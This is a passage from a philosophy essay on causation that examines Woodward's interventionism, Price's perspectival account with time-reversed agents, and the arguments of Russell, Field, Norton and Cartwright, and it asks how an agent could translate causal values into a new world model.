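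Pearl's version is more vulnerable to the charge. His do-operator changes only the mechanism that sets X and leaves every other mechanism in place, including any that connects X to Y. Woodward's definition does not mention that connection.

A circular definition can also be informative if it rules things out, and Woodward's definition conflicts with other theories of causation. In the bacterium *E. coli*, a protein blocks production of the enzyme that digests lactose. Lactose disables this protein, which allows the bacterium to make the enzyme. Changing whether lactose is present changes whether the enzyme appears, so lactose is a cause by Woodward's definition. Some other theories require a continuous process that carries energy or momentum from cause to effect. They imply that lactose is not a cause, because no such process connects it to the enzyme. Woodward thinks biologists agree with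 him that it is.

Baumgartner and Drouet accept for the sake of argument that the definition is not viciously circular, but they argue that applying it leads to a regress. To establish that the coin toss is an intervention on treatment, one must first establish that the toss causes treatment. Under Woodward's definition of a cause, this requires intervening on the toss with a further variable, which must itself be shown to cause the toss, and so on without end. Yet everyone knows that a coin toss can be used to assign treatment in a drug trial. Baumgartner and Drouet conclude that people must have some other understanding of causation, such as one based on probabilities and order in time.

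The regress limits what someone could justify from the definition alone, but the coin may still meet the conditions. Inquiry therefore has to begin from causal assumptions that cannot come from the definition, and people's default trust in their own actions is a plausible source of them. Agency could then be indispensable to learning about causes without being part of what a cause is.

### Causes in a world without people

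Woodward holds that a relation people can exploit would persist if they could not exploit it, if their beliefs were different, or if they had never existed. He writes in the 2003 book that denying this would involve "a bizarre and magical way of thinking", because it would mean that acquiring the power to change X helps to create the connection between X and Y. When chemists learn to make a new drug, for example, their skill does not make the drug effective. Woodward allows that agency helps to explain why people have the concept of causation and how they test causal claims, but insists that it is in no way "constitutive" of causation.

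Woodward has two supporting arguments. The first is that experiments would make little sense if the truth of a causal claim depended partly on the experimenter's beliefs or expectations. *Causal Projectivism, Agency, and Objectivity* (Popa 2016) takes this argument as its main target. The second is that if the world contained only correlations, and creatures projected causation onto it, the projection would be wasted effort, and it is unclear why natural selection would have favoured it.

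These arguments don't quite refute Price, who can say about causes in a world without people what colour theorists say about sunsets in a world without eyes. He replies to the evolutionary argument by saying that "here" and "now" also depend on a speaker's location, yet are essential to creatures who must act at a particular place and time. He can also accept Woodward's claim that the notion of causation includes independence from human beings, because this is a claim about the concept, and ordinary thought about colour includes the same independence.

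Woodward's later work makes the gap harder to close. In *Methodology, Ontology, and Interventionism*, Woodward (2014) defends interventionism as a contribution to methodology, not as a theory of what causation fundamentally is. On this view, scientists can use interventionism to work out what a causal claim commits them to, but it leaves open what in the world makes the claim true.

Popa questions whether objectivity requires independence from agents. She argues that if every deliberating agent has a viewpoint with the same structure, causal claims will have the same truth values for all of them, even if that viewpoint is part of the concept of causation. This weaker kind of objectivity would be enough for translating values, because all adequate models could share a canonical target that still depended on something common to all agents. Woodward's stronger claim would also secure that target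 if it were true, but it isn't needed if all agents share one causal viewpoint. Price denies that they must share one, partly because he thinks that in some remote regions of the universe nothing would settle which way causation runs.

### Three grades of causal understanding

The definition of an intervention describes a relation that can hold with no agent present, but a creature may be able to use such relations without thinking of them as independent of agents. Woodward distinguishes three kinds of agent with increasing grades of understanding, each of which lets a creature learn from more kinds of events. An animal with purely egocentric understanding that gets food by pressing a lever will press it again, but it learns nothing from seeing another animal press the lever. An animal with what Woodward calls an agent causal viewpoint can also learn from the successes of others, and one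 with a fully causal viewpoint can learn even from events in which nobody acts.

Woodward borrows an example of the last grade from the primate researchers Michael Tomasello and Josep Call. An ape sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. If it understood that the movement of the branch brought the fruit down, it could shake the branch itself, or pull a vine attached to it, even if it had never done so before. Tomasello and Call wrote in 1997 that most primatologists would be astounded to see this. Woodward adds that animals seem to transfer little between what they learn by watching one event follow another and what they learn by acting, though he notes that both points are in dispute.

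A creature with the third grade can therefore use what it observes to guide its actions. It can also doubt its own successes. The doctor can ask whether her patients would have recovered if the drug had reached them in some other way, because she thinks that whether the drug and the recovery are related doesn't depend on what she does. A purely egocentric creature can't ask this, since it knows only that recoveries follow when it hands out pills.

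The variables a creature uses can also limit what it can learn. Woodward suggests that apes may recognise weight only by the effort of lifting, which would explain why they stack boxes so badly. To understand that a heavy box needs support from below, one has to think of weight as a property the box has even when nobody is lifting it. An agent that came to think of weight this way would be changing its ontology as well as learning new causal relations.

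Woodward's grades describe how a creature comes to represent causes as independent of itself, but reaching the third grade does not show that causal relations are as independent of agents as they then appear. Price points out that people progress similarly with colour, from private experience to a property they attribute to objects, and that this property still reflects the kind of eyes they have. The grades also do not establish whether all creatures that reach the third would arrive at the same causes.

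### Serious possibilities

Woodward concedes that causal judgements depend partly on which possibilities people take seriously, as when they ignore a distant stranger who could have brought antibiotics. Kowalenko, in *Manipulationism, Ceteris Paribus Laws, and the Bugbear of Background Knowledge*, examines a harder case, in which a boulder falls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Nobody would say that the boulder caused her survival. But if the model also includes a second boulder that would have killed her had the first not made her duck, an intervention that stopped the first boulder would lead to her death, so its fall counts as a cause of her survival. Woodward objects that this is a different causal system. Kowalenko replies that interventionists often consider changed systems, for instance when they ask whether a law about copper wires also holds for wires of other materials,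 so they need some way to decide which changes are relevant.

Woodward lists four considerations that bear on whether a possibility is serious: how probable it is in the circumstances, what morality and custom lead people to expect, whether current technology could bring it about, and what the investigator is interested in. He doubts that any algorithm could combine them and describes some as subjective and others as objective. Kowalenko thinks that even the probabilities depend on which theory one accepts. Followers of Marx and of Max Weber, for example, would disagree about how likely a group's religious beliefs are to affect its wealth.

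The concession does not change the result of any intervention, as in the antibiotics example, but it matters for any value that contains the word "cause". Someone who wants never to cause a death does not usually mean to accept responsibility for every death they could have prevented. To restate that value in a new world model, an agent would need to know the interventional structure and judge which possibilities are serious. That judgement depends partly on moral expectations, which are themselves among the values to be translated.

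## Price's argument that causal direction depends on a deliberator's viewpoint

People who disagree about which possibilities are serious may disagree about which events to call causes, but they still agree on which way causation runs. Nobody thinks that the hiker's ducking made the boulder fall. In *Causal Perspectivalism*, Price (2005) argues that even this direction depends on the standpoint of whoever is judging. He observes that everyday concepts often depend on the user's situation more than people realise, and that science often exposes this dependence. The sign of it is that creatures in other circumstances would apply the same concept to different things. For causation, the relevant situation is that of someone deciding what to do.

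### Options and fixtures

In Price's template, a deliberating agent divides all matters of fact into options, which she takes herself to be able to decide, and fixtures, which are everything else. She controls some options directly and achieves others indirectly, through her choices among the direct ones. The fixtures include whatever she already knows and whatever she could in principle find out before she chooses.

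Suppose the neighbour is deciding after lunch whether to visit the convalescent man. Setting out is a direct option, and his good spirits this evening are an indirect one. What he told her by phone this morning is a fixture she knows. How he seemed to his nurse at breakfast is a fixture she could discover by asking. Whether his brother will ring tonight lies in the future, and she can't find it out in time, but it is also a fixture because she has no say in it.

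Everything she could find out must be a fixture, because she cannot coherently use a fact as an input to her decision and also expect the decision to settle it. Suppose she thought that visiting this afternoon could make the man have been cheerful this morning, and that she could first ring the nurse to ask how he had been. If the nurse reported a bad morning, she could still visit, and the visit would not have had the effect she expected. She also can't take herself to know that she will visit while she still takes the matter to be open. In Price's words, "Control trumps a claim to knowledge". Popa points out that, on this view, an all-knowing being could not deliberate, because all its facts would be fixtures and it would have no options.

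In these terms, acting turns an option into a fixture. On this account, causes come before their effects because human agents treat the whole past as a fixture. The agency theory identifies causes with means, so if no past event is an option, no present act can be a means to one, and therefore none can cause one.

A small calculation shows the effect of choosing different fixtures. Suppose the man is cheerful on half of all mornings, and the neighbour visits after 80% of the cheerful mornings and 20% of the others. Whatever the morning was like, the man is in good spirits on 90% of evenings after a visit and 10% of evenings without one. A diary of these days would show that visits are correlated with both cheerful mornings and good evenings. The neighbour, deciding freely this afternoon, holds the morning fixed, so for her the chance that it was cheerful is 0.5 whether or not she visits.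 A different agent might instead hold the evening fixed and treat the morning as open.

| Who is judging | Chance of a cheerful morning with a visit, and without | Chance of a good evening with a visit, and without |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reading the diary | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| An agent who holds the morning fixed | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| An agent who holds the evening fixed | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 |

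For the agent who holds the evening fixed, a visit is a means to a cheerful morning and has no influence on the evening. The arrows in this agent's model run from evening to visit to morning, and in the other agent's model they run the opposite way. Both agents rely on the same diary, and their models fit it equally well.

The rule about knowledge does not by itself put the whole past among the fixtures. The neighbour cannot find out whether it rained on her street on a particular day in 1850, yet she does not think it is up to her. In *The Practical Arrow*, a 2022 commentary on work by the philosopher Jenann Ismael, Price holds that physics explains how people predict the consequences of their actions, but that explaining why they cannot affect the past also requires reference to their orientation in time as agents. The template therefore takes an agent's orientation as given and shows how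 a direction of causation follows from it.

### Agents for whom time runs the other way

Price's main argument asks what would happen if that orientation were different. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. There could be regions of the universe where entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, falls in the direction we call the future instead of rising.
2. Intelligent agents in such a region would remember what we call the future and make plans about what we call the past, so they would judge causes to run the opposite way.
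3. Their judgement would be as good as ours.
4. So which of two events is the cause and which the effect depends on the judge's standpoint.

Such regions are conceivable because the basic laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time. In the published version of the 2005 paper, as quoted in *The Fate of Causal Structure under Time Reversal* (2022), Price writes that for these creatures "the causal arrow runs directly counter to the way it runs for us", and he calls the symmetry of the laws close to a "trump card" for his view.

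Price supports the third step by appealing to modesty. He argues that there is no neutral position from which our orientation is the correct one, and that assuming there is gives the human viewpoint a god-like priority. He compares his opponents to people who resisted Copernicus. Woodward had written that the notion of causation arose because there are situations in which "we" could manipulate one thing by manipulating another. Price replies that the word "we" can't be dropped, since agents in a different situation would pick out different relations, or the same relations in reverse.

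Woodward's definition of an intervention does not obviously favor either causal direction. Its four conditions refer to causes and causal paths but not to temporal order. An agent who holds the evening fixed could apply them to its own reversed arrows and find interventions that satisfy them, with histories in what we call the future. Price concludes that interventions are not a single natural kind that people discover through their actions, because nature allows at least two ways of classifying events as interventions.

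However, symmetrical laws may not be enough to make opposite causal judgements equally good. A film of a stone breaking a window can be run backwards, so that the fragments fly together and throw the stone out. If the laws are symmetrical, this reversed sequence is physically possible, but it doesn't follow that someone watching the film backwards is right to say that the fragments caused the throw. "Running the world backwards" may mean reversing only the order of events, or reversing their causal relations too, and the laws don't determine which. Price therefore needs the point about modesty as well as the symmetry of the laws.

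### Foreigners

Price explains what it would mean for causation to depend on a standpoint by comparing it with being a foreigner. People on both sides of a border mean the same thing by "foreigner", but each side applies the word to the other, and neither is mistaken. Foreigners are real, and they exist whether or not anyone is looking at them. People hold false beliefs about them that scientists could correct, for example by finding out where they live. Still, travellers who hear foreigners call them foreigners learn that being a foreigner is less objective than it had seemed at home.

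Similarly, Price accepts that visits cause good spirits, as human beings use the word "cause", and that people can be right or wrong about particular cases. But he argues that agents with the opposite orientation could use the same concept correctly and conclude that good spirits cause visits.

The comparison may make causation more objective than Price intends. Whether Marie is a foreigner depends on who is speaking, but she is a foreigner in Japan whoever is speaking, so Marie and the Japanese can agree about it. Likewise, any agent, whichever way it faces in time, could accept the rows of the table above, for example that a visit is a means to a good evening for those who hold the morning fixed. *Perspectivism with Objetivity, Causal and Temporal* (Liz and Vázquez 2018) develops a similar objectivist reading of Price, in which a perspective is distinct from the subjects who can adopt it.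 On such a reading, a world model could include the arrows together with the orientation they belong to, and two agents facing opposite ways in time could translate each other's causal values much as travellers translate "foreigner".

Price uses the word "foreigner" to illustrate two ways in which someone's use of a concept may differ from ours. He calls the difference between us and the people across the border intramodal, because both groups belong to tribes and the word works in the same way for both. If our distant descendants had no tribes, they would have no use for the word, and he calls that difference extramodal. In the case of causation, agents with the opposite orientation in time differ from us intramodally, while creatures that never act, like Dummett's intelligent trees, differ from us extramodally.

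The trees provide much weaker evidence about causation than the reversed agents. Trees might have no use for the concept of causation, but a creature that never counted would have no use for the number of sheep in a field, and the number would still be the same. Reversed agents do use the concept, and they apply it to the same events with cause and effect swapped.

### Why Price gave up the 1993 position

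Agents of very different strength, such as a giant and a creature too weak to lift a stone, can agree about causes, as Menzies and Price claimed in 1993, but they agree only because they all treat the past as fixed. An agent that treated the future as fixed instead would extrapolate just as carefully and conclude that every causal arrow points the other way.

Looking back, Price thinks the important factors are what agents can know before they act and what they take to be under their control. Time-reversed agents are the most dramatic way to vary these factors. He admits that the example's science-fiction flavour puts many readers off, and says that varying the same factors can produce other viewpoints, including the everyday case of people who disagree about which possibilities are serious.

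The dramatic cases pose less of a problem for value translation than the everyday ones. An agent that moves from classical to quantum physics keeps its memories and goes on planning for the same future, so its causal arrows would not reverse on Price's account. Similarly, the corridor agent did not start trying to influence where it had been when it learned about a fifth square. An agent's knowledge and powers may well change, though, and if such changes altered causal structure itself, that structure would be a poor guide for carrying values from the old model to the new.

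### Two wormholes

Price also uses the possibility of reversed agents to argue against people who want a more objective account of causation than his. Nearly everyone believes that distant galaxies contain causes and that these causes come before their effects, as they do here. Price asks what justifies the belief that they come before their effects.

Price imagines a distant region connected to ours by only two wormholes, which are hypothetical tunnels through space and time. If we send one of a matched pair of clocks through each wormhole, the clocks come out running in opposite directions in time, and nothing determines which of them is right. Suppose the region contains a flash of lightning and a burning tree. An explorer who arrives through one wormhole might meet the flash first and think of ways to save the tree by preventing it, while an explorer who arrives through the other meets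 the burning tree first. Price thinks that what we could manipulate there, and by what means, would depend on which wormhole we used.

This creates a dilemma for the objectivist. If they settle the direction of causation by asking what an agent from here could do there, Price says, the answer depends on the agent's route. If they insist that there is a true direction whatever the route, it is hard to see how anyone could know it, and the same doubt applies to neighbouring galaxies that we have always assumed to be like our own. Price compares the question to whether it is "now" night on a distant planet, which is meaningless in relativity until someone specifies a frame of reference. He could not have used the dilemma in 1993, because it requires more than one possible causal viewpoint.

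An objectivist can look for a third way out in the region beyond the wormholes itself, without appealing to an unknowable fact. Ismael's *Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation* bases the direction of causation on an objective fact, the direction in which entropy rises. If entropy rises one way throughout the region, one of the explorers will see smoke and ash gather into a tree, and the objectivist can say that this explorer has cause and effect reversed there. If entropy rises in neither direction, the objectivist can say that causation has no direction there, just as there is no "down" in space far from any star or planet.

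The example of "down" also suggests a reply to the argument from reversed agents. People in Spain and New Zealand point in nearly opposite directions when asked which way is down, and both are right because gravity pulls them in those directions. The right answer depends on where a person is, so it changes for a Spaniard who visits New Zealand. Reversed agents might similarly be right about causes in their own region, as we are about causes in ours, and each side would be wrong about the other's. If so, the two sides could not both be right when they give opposite accounts of the same pair of events.

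Statistical patterns can also indicate a causal direction. The diary of mornings, visits and evenings was neutral because its events form a simple chain. The case is different if two neighbours each toss a fair coin to decide independently whether to visit, and the man is in good spirits if at least one of them comes. On evenings when he is in good spirits, each neighbour has come with probability 2/3 and both have come with probability 1/3, whereas independence would require 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. A reversed agent who takes the man's mood to be the cause of the visits must add a link between the visits to fit these probabilities, while our own model needs no such link. This is some reason to think that the world favours one direction, although the reversed model still fits and its extra complexity does not prove it false.

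Price can reply that patterns of this kind do not explain why causal direction matters to anyone. For example, a neighbour who wants the man to be happy has no obvious reason to care which model has fewer arrows. In *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation*, Price and Weslake argue that a theory of causal direction should help explain why people can act for the sake of future ends but not past ones. They call this the Practical Relevance Constraint.

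The objectivist can also answer this by arguing that rising entropy may explain why there are records of the past but not of the future, and so why agents can find out about the past before they act. Price can accept this explanation. In a talk published by the foundational physics organisation FQxI (2026), the physicist Carlo Rovelli likewise traces causation's direction in time to that of agency, then points out that agents are themselves physical systems.

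Both sides can therefore accept that physics explains agents' orientation in time. They disagree about whether the direction of causation belongs to the physical surroundings or to the agents those surroundings produce. This makes a difference only for an agent whose orientation is opposite to that of its surroundings, like one of the two explorers. Such an explorer may not get on well, because plans that had always worked at home would fail where fires turned ash back into wood. That would be a reason to regard the explorer's causal judgements as worse than a local agent's. Price's claim that opposite judgements are equally good is most plausible when each agent is at home, but in that case the objectivist can agree that both are right.

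### DeWitt's pragmatist realism

DeWitt (2026), in *Pragmatist Realism about Causation*, argues that one can explain causal thinking by its practical uses without accepting perspectivalism. DeWitt thinks Price's positive argument rests on an unacceptable premise. Building on Woodward's work, DeWitt proposes instead that people identify causes through human concerns and practices, but that the causal relation they identify is objective and does not depend on any agent's perspective. DeWitt defends this view against Price's criticisms and considers Ismael's perspectivalism consistent with it.

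The compass illustrates how both halves of the position can be true. Sailors took an interest in the earth's magnetic field because they needed to steer, and a creature that never travelled might never have formed the idea of magnetic north. But the field existed before there were ships, and its direction does not depend on where anyone wants to sail. Similarly, people might have come to think about causes only because they act, even though the causal relations they found do not depend on action.

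Price would reply that the compass has only one field to point along, whereas reversed agents would use causal concepts just as successfully in the opposite direction. The realist then has to explain what makes one direction correct, perhaps by appealing to rising entropy, or accept that both relations are objective and that an agent's orientation determines which one it calls causation. The second option would keep the facts independent of agents, but it would give Price much of what he wants, because what "cause" refers to would depend on the speaker, as it does with "foreigner".

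On either kind of realism, causal structure could still serve as a canonical target for translating values. If the surroundings determine causal direction, adequate models share the same arrows. If there are two objective relations, adequate models share both, and a translator also has to know which one the values refer to. For example, someone who values helping wants her visits to bring about good evenings. A translation that gave her cheerful mornings instead would lose what she cared about, even if it kept the word "help".

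### Popa's detached agent

Popa argues that a shared viewpoint makes causal claims objective enough, starting from Price's remark that, for basic physical reasons, all human beings have the same general perspective. Unlike Price, Popa takes the theory to be about what causation is as well as why people came to talk of it.

One difficulty is that people differ about what is fixed and what is optional. Popa gives the example of an accountant who dreams of being a writer but can't afford to give up her job. She treats the job as fixed, but she can still see that the hours she spends on accounts may affect the quality of her writing, and that working fewer of them might improve it. Her causal judgement does not depend on which options she currently has.

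Popa explains this by imagining a detached agent, who moves from "I can bring about Y by means of X" to "X is a means of bringing about Y". The detached claim leaves out who can do X, but it still belongs to an agent's point of view, because only agents have a use for means and ends. Unlike an appeal to an ideal agent, it does not require complete knowledge. This is an advantage because experimenters often reach sound causal conclusions with incomplete information. People learn detached claims from their own successes and failures, then apply them to agents with different abilities.

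This is a good answer to the everyday cases. Suppose the man's brother can't influence whether the neighbour visits and has learned at noon that she will. He has to take as given something that she can decide, but he can understand as well as she can that her visit is a means of cheering the man up. A change in an agent's powers or knowledge would then leave its causal structure unchanged, provided that the agent can detach its judgements from its own position. De Blanc's corridor agent can't do this because its model is purely egocentric.

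Popa also argues that Woodward needs the same weaker kind of objectivity. Woodward defines a direct cause relative to a set of variables, which an investigator chooses. He revised the theory in reply to a similar criticism from Michael Strevens, so that adding variables can reveal causal relations but never remove them. Popa doubts that this is enough, because investigators who take different possibilities seriously may choose sets that are not finer or coarser versions of each other, and so disagree about direct causes. This dependence on investigators is milder than the one Price describes, because two investigators can each work out what follows from the other's set, and Popa gives no reason to think that a different choice of variables would make the evening mood a cause of the afternoon visit.

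The appeal to a detached agent works less well for time-reversed agents. They too have options and fixtures and reason from means to ends, so they share the structure of deliberation on which Popa relies, but they count different things as options and fixtures. A reversed agent could set aside its personal abilities and goals and still conclude that a visit is a means of bringing about a cheerful morning. A shared structure of deliberation therefore does not guarantee that all possible agents will agree about causes, unless it includes a shared direction in time.

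Popa could make that temporal direction part of the common perspective, and Price's remark about human beings would support this. Objectivity would then mean agreement among agents who face the same way in time as we do, which includes every agent anyone has encountered. This is a weaker objectivity than Woodward claims for causation, but an agent replacing one world model with another needs to agree only with its later self.

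## Russell's case against causation in fundamental physics, and the replies

An agent could also lose its old causal structure by adopting a better model that contains no causes. Russell (1912), in *On the Notion of Cause*, held that the most advanced sciences already provide such models. He pointed out that the word "cause" never occurs in gravitational astronomy, and he wanted philosophers to stop using it. According to Price, in *Where would we be without counterfactuals?*, Russell first gave the paper as his presidential address to the Aristotelian Society on 4 November 1912. Russell's paper contains several separate arguments, and a reply to one may not answer the others.

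### Same cause, same effect

Russell first works out what philosophers mean by the law of causality. He concludes that it must be roughly that, for any event e₁, there is an event e₂ and a time interval τ such that whenever e₁ occurs, e₂ follows after τ.

The interval between cause and effect can't be zero. If a cause lasted for a while and ended where its effect began, only its last part would be next to the effect. But that part has an earlier and a later half, the later half can be halved again, and so on, so we would never arrive at the true cause. A cause that didn't change would avoid this problem, but it would be very odd for it to remain the same for a time and then suddenly produce its effect.

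If time passes between a cause and its effect, something can happen in between to prevent the effect. In Russell's example, he puts a penny into a ticket machine, but an earthquake upsets the machine before his ticket comes out. To guarantee the ticket, the cause would have to include the absence of earthquakes and of everything else that might interfere. But a causal law is informative only if its events can happen more than once. "Putting a penny in the slot" happens often because the description omits the temperature of the penny and the state of the surroundings. An event described this loosely does not guarantee its effect, and with enough detail added to guarantee it, the event would almost certainly never recur.

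Russell thinks sciences therefore move away from rules of this kind as they improve. It is useful at first to observe that unsupported bodies fall, but how fast they fall depends on their shape and the density of the air. Even in a vacuum, it depends on latitude, altitude and, in theory, the positions of the sun and moon.

This is a strong argument against the idea that science looks for invariable sequences of events. It is weaker against causation, because it assumes that a cause has to guarantee its effect. Eagle (2007), in *Pragmatic Causation*, rejects that assumption and treats causes as events that make a difference. Suppose Slim shoots Bruce, who dies. The shot didn't guarantee his death, since somebody might have jumped in the way, but Bruce would have lived if Slim had not fired. That remains true even though Bruce would have died if Sharon had shot him instead. We can say that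 the shot made a difference without listing everything that could have interfered. Similarly, a drug trial can show that a drug helps even though no two patients are in exactly the same circumstances.

Russell still gives everyday causal claims a limited role. He calls a system practically isolated if outside conditions could disturb it by more than some chosen margin, but there is reason to believe that they won't. He thinks that people who say A causes B have found a very simple system of this sort, and he considers it fortunate that such systems exist. In his view, causal claims help scientists discover laws but have no place in a finished theory.

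### Formulas that run both ways

Russell argues that in a mature science, differential equations take the place of causal rules. Given the positions and velocities of a set of gravitating bodies at one instant, the equations determine their positions at every other instant. He finds nothing in this that can be called a cause or an effect: "there is merely a formula". The relation between the state of the system and the way its motion is changing stays the same from case to case, so the equations can apply even if no event ever recurs.

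A science can use functions and still describe causes. Like Russell's formulas, Pearl's causal models consist of functions and apply to combinations of values that nobody has observed. But Pearl's models also specify which function an intervention replaces.

A ball rolls along a frictionless track at 2 metres per second and passes the 10-metre mark after 5 seconds. The law of motion implies that it started at 0 metres and will be at 20 metres after 10 seconds. If its speed at the 10-metre mark were 3 metres per second instead, applying the law forwards would put the ball at 25 metres after 10 seconds. Applying it backwards would put the ball's starting point 5 metres behind the zero mark. Someone who pushes the ball as it passes expects to change where it will be, but not where it started. She treats the push as an interruption of the undisturbed motion and assumes that the earlier motion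 stays as it was. The equation for the undisturbed ball doesn't require this assumption. We could add her hand to the system and write equations for the hand and the ball, but we would again have to choose whether to hold the past fixed as soon as we asked what would happen if the hand moved differently.

The example also illustrates Russell's argument about direction. The equations determine the past from the future in the same sense that they determine the future from the past. So if causing something meant determining it, effects would cause their causes. Russell accepts that the past would have been different if our present wishes were different, because those wishes have a history. He thinks people feel differently about the past and the future mainly because they can remember only the past. Price's account of fixtures similarly starts from what agents can find out before they act.

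Eagle replies that the direction of causation could come from something other than the laws, such as the rise of entropy. Eagle also argues that the laws let earlier and later states determine each other only for complete states of a system. One kind of local event may always lead to another that can also arise in other ways, as when a heavy stone breaks a window that a hammer could have broken.

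Russell anticipated the second reply. Many things can cause a man's death, he says, but only because "death" is such a vague description. If we take the cause to be a dose of arsenic and the effect to be the exact state of the world five minutes later, one cause has many possible effects. This seems right, so counting possible causes and effects is a poor way to establish a direction. Russell's point does not affect Eagle's first reply, however. His argument shows at most that the direction of causation is not in the equations of motion, and something else in the physical world might still provide it.

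### The past light cone

Russell wrote before physicists had fully absorbed relativity, which limits how much of the universe can interfere with a ticket machine. Since nothing travels faster than light, only events close enough for light to arrive in time can affect what happens at a given place and moment. These events make up its past light cone, which widens quickly as we go back in time. An hour before a patient recovers, the cone includes everything within about 1.08 billion kilometres of the patient, further than Jupiter is from the sun.

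Field (2003) revives Russell's case against causation in *Causation in a Physical World*. In Eagle's account of the argument in *Causal Fictionalism* (2023), the laws determine an event only from the state of a complete cross-section of its past light cone, because something from any part left out might interfere. Swallowing a pill therefore never suffices for recovery an hour later. The whole cross-section does suffice, but nobody could use it as a means to anything. It also includes every patch of empty space from which a fatal burst of radiation might have come, and the laws do not single out the pill over those patches as the real cause.

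Eagle's later paper explains why it isn't quite enough to reply, as before, that causes need only make a difference. The laws and the fact that the patient swallowed the pill are together compatible with almost any outcome, because the rest of the cross-section could be in almost any state. To say what difference the pill makes, we also need to know something about its surroundings, for example that interference is improbable. Eagle argues that the laws of physics do not supply such probabilities.

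However, the actual state of the surroundings is a physical fact, and it can supply what is missing. Suppose we keep the rest of the cross-section as it is, replace the drug with a dummy pill and apply the laws forwards in time. If the laws are deterministic, they determine whether the patient recovers, although nobody could calculate the answer. Replacing a pebble near Jupiter would almost certainly make no difference to the recovery, so this procedure also distinguishes the drug from the pebble.

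Eagle objects that complete information about the actual state would leave no room for deliberation, since it would already settle what the agent will do. This is a good reason why nobody could choose a treatment this way, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about what would have happened with the dummy pill. Still, the procedure changes one thing at one time and then works towards the future, as the person who pushes the ball does. Field's argument shows that a causal claim depends on more than the laws. It depends partly on the surroundings, but also on holding the past fixed, which neither the laws nor the surroundings require.

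### Norton's dilemma

Norton (2024), in *The Metaphysics of Causation*, argues that no general principle of cause and effect underlies all the sciences. If such a principle restricts what the sciences can say about the world, its defenders have to state a restriction that holds everywhere, and Norton thinks they have always failed. Isaac Newton called it absurd that one body could act on another at a distance with nothing between them, yet his theory of gravity became the standard example of such action. Nineteenth-century philosophers equated causation with determinism, but quantum mechanics later gave only probabilities for what happens next. Many now say that causes change the probabilities of their effects. Norton thinks this will fail too, because some things are indefinite without having any probabilities.

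His best-known example comes from an earlier paper, *Causation as Folk Science* (2003). A small mass rests at the very top of a smooth dome. Norton chooses the shape of the dome so that, in suitable units, Newton's second law becomes

d²r/dt² = √r,

where r is the distance the mass has slid from the top. One solution is that r remains 0 for ever. But for any time T, the mass can also stay at rest until T and then slide according to

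r = (t − T)⁴/144.

Differentiating this twice gives (t − T)²/12, which is the square root of r, so the law holds throughout. The mass may therefore sit still for any length of time and then slide off in any direction, with nothing to set it moving. Newton's theory also assigns no probabilities to the different values of T.

The dome's curvature has to be infinite at its highest point, and no surface made of atoms could have this shape. So the example isn't evidence that real objects start to move without a cause, but it shows that Newton's laws, at least as Norton reads them, don't include the principle that every change has a cause.

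The other possibility is that the principle does not restrict the sciences, and calling something a cause only attaches a label to it. In 2003 Norton called this label an empty honorific. He now thinks that was too simple, because labels can be useful, especially when they follow real distinctions. He compares causal labels to florists' division of plants into flowers and weeds, which helps their business but has no deeper basis in botany, and to chemists' division of substances into organic and inorganic, which they discovered by experiment and use to choose their methods.

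The two comparisons suggest different views of causation, since whether a plant is a weed depends on what people want in their gardens, but whether a compound contains carbon does not. Norton accepts an interventionist use of "cause" as a label for processes that people can manipulate, and says that the distinction was there before anyone labelled it, which makes causes more like organic compounds than like weeds. His dilemma defeats a universal principle of causality, but particular causal relations don't need one, just as there can be waves in water, air and electromagnetic fields without a principle that every process is a wave.

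### Cartwright's insurance letter

Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, agrees with Russell that causal laws do not follow from what she calls laws of association, which describe how often or how regularly things occur together. She includes the equations of physics among these. But she argues that we still need causal laws to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones.

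Cartwright's main example is a letter from TIAA, which insured college teachers. The company told her that its policyholders live longer on average than people insured by commercial companies, but that it wouldn't be true to say she would live longer if she bought a policy. Cartwright (2009) returned to the letter thirty years later in *How To Do Things With Causes*. She began her explanation with the customers, who are college professors and presumably live longer than average whoever insures them. Buying a policy is therefore a bad strategy for living longer, and Cartwright takes this to be an objective fact that does not depend on anyone's theories or desires. The same holds for the fact that spraying oil on swamps helps to stop malaria and burying contaminated blankets doesn't.

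Comparing professors only with other professors should make the advantage of holding a policy disappear, but better statistics don't remove the need for causal knowledge here, because we have to know which groups to compare. Cartwright discusses graduate admissions at Berkeley, where a smaller proportion of women than of men were admitted. The difference mostly vanished when researchers looked at each department separately, because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Eagle's later paper adapts the case with invented figures for students who apply either mid-year or in the main round.

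| Department | Admitted, mid-year | Admitted, main round |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0 of 15 | 6 of 135 |
| Spanish | 5 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Both together | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 16 of 160 (10%) |

Mid-year applicants are admitted at a higher rate overall but at a lower rate in each department. Cartwright's rule for assessing a strategy is to calculate its chance of success under each arrangement of the other causes, then average the results, weighting each by how common that arrangement is. Three-quarters of the applicants in the table choose English. For a student whose department we don't know, the chance of admission is therefore 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 5% mid-year, and 0.75 × 6/135 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 13.3% in the main round. Applying mid-year would not improve the student's chances.

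The rule requires dividing applicants by department because the choice of department affects admission. Cartwright says nobody would have drawn any conclusion if the figures had reversed when applicants were divided by roller-skating ability, since skating has nothing to do with admission. Dividing by the wrong variable can make a real cause look ineffective or a useless strategy look effective. We need causal knowledge to choose the right variables, so Cartwright concludes that if the effectiveness of strategies is objective, causal laws must be too.

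Russell could answer that strategies belong to everyday life and that a complete physics would not need them. But it is hard to see what a person would then use to decide anything. Eagle argues that if we divide cases by every physical condition that might matter, each case already includes what the person will do, so there is no choice left to assess. If we include only some conditions, we again have to choose which ones. Eagle mentions a decision theory by the philosopher Alice van 't Hoff for people who reject causation. It uses facts about what would have happened, but it also needs a division into large-scale states, probabilities for those states and a measure of similarity between possible worlds. Eagle doesn't think pure physics supplies these.

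Cartwright's argument therefore makes causal information hard to give up, but leaves open whether that information is fundamental. The argument is also weaker against Price than she may have wanted, because a strategy can work regardless of what anyone believes or desires and still be a strategy only for agents who treat the past as fixed.

### Causes in the work of physicists

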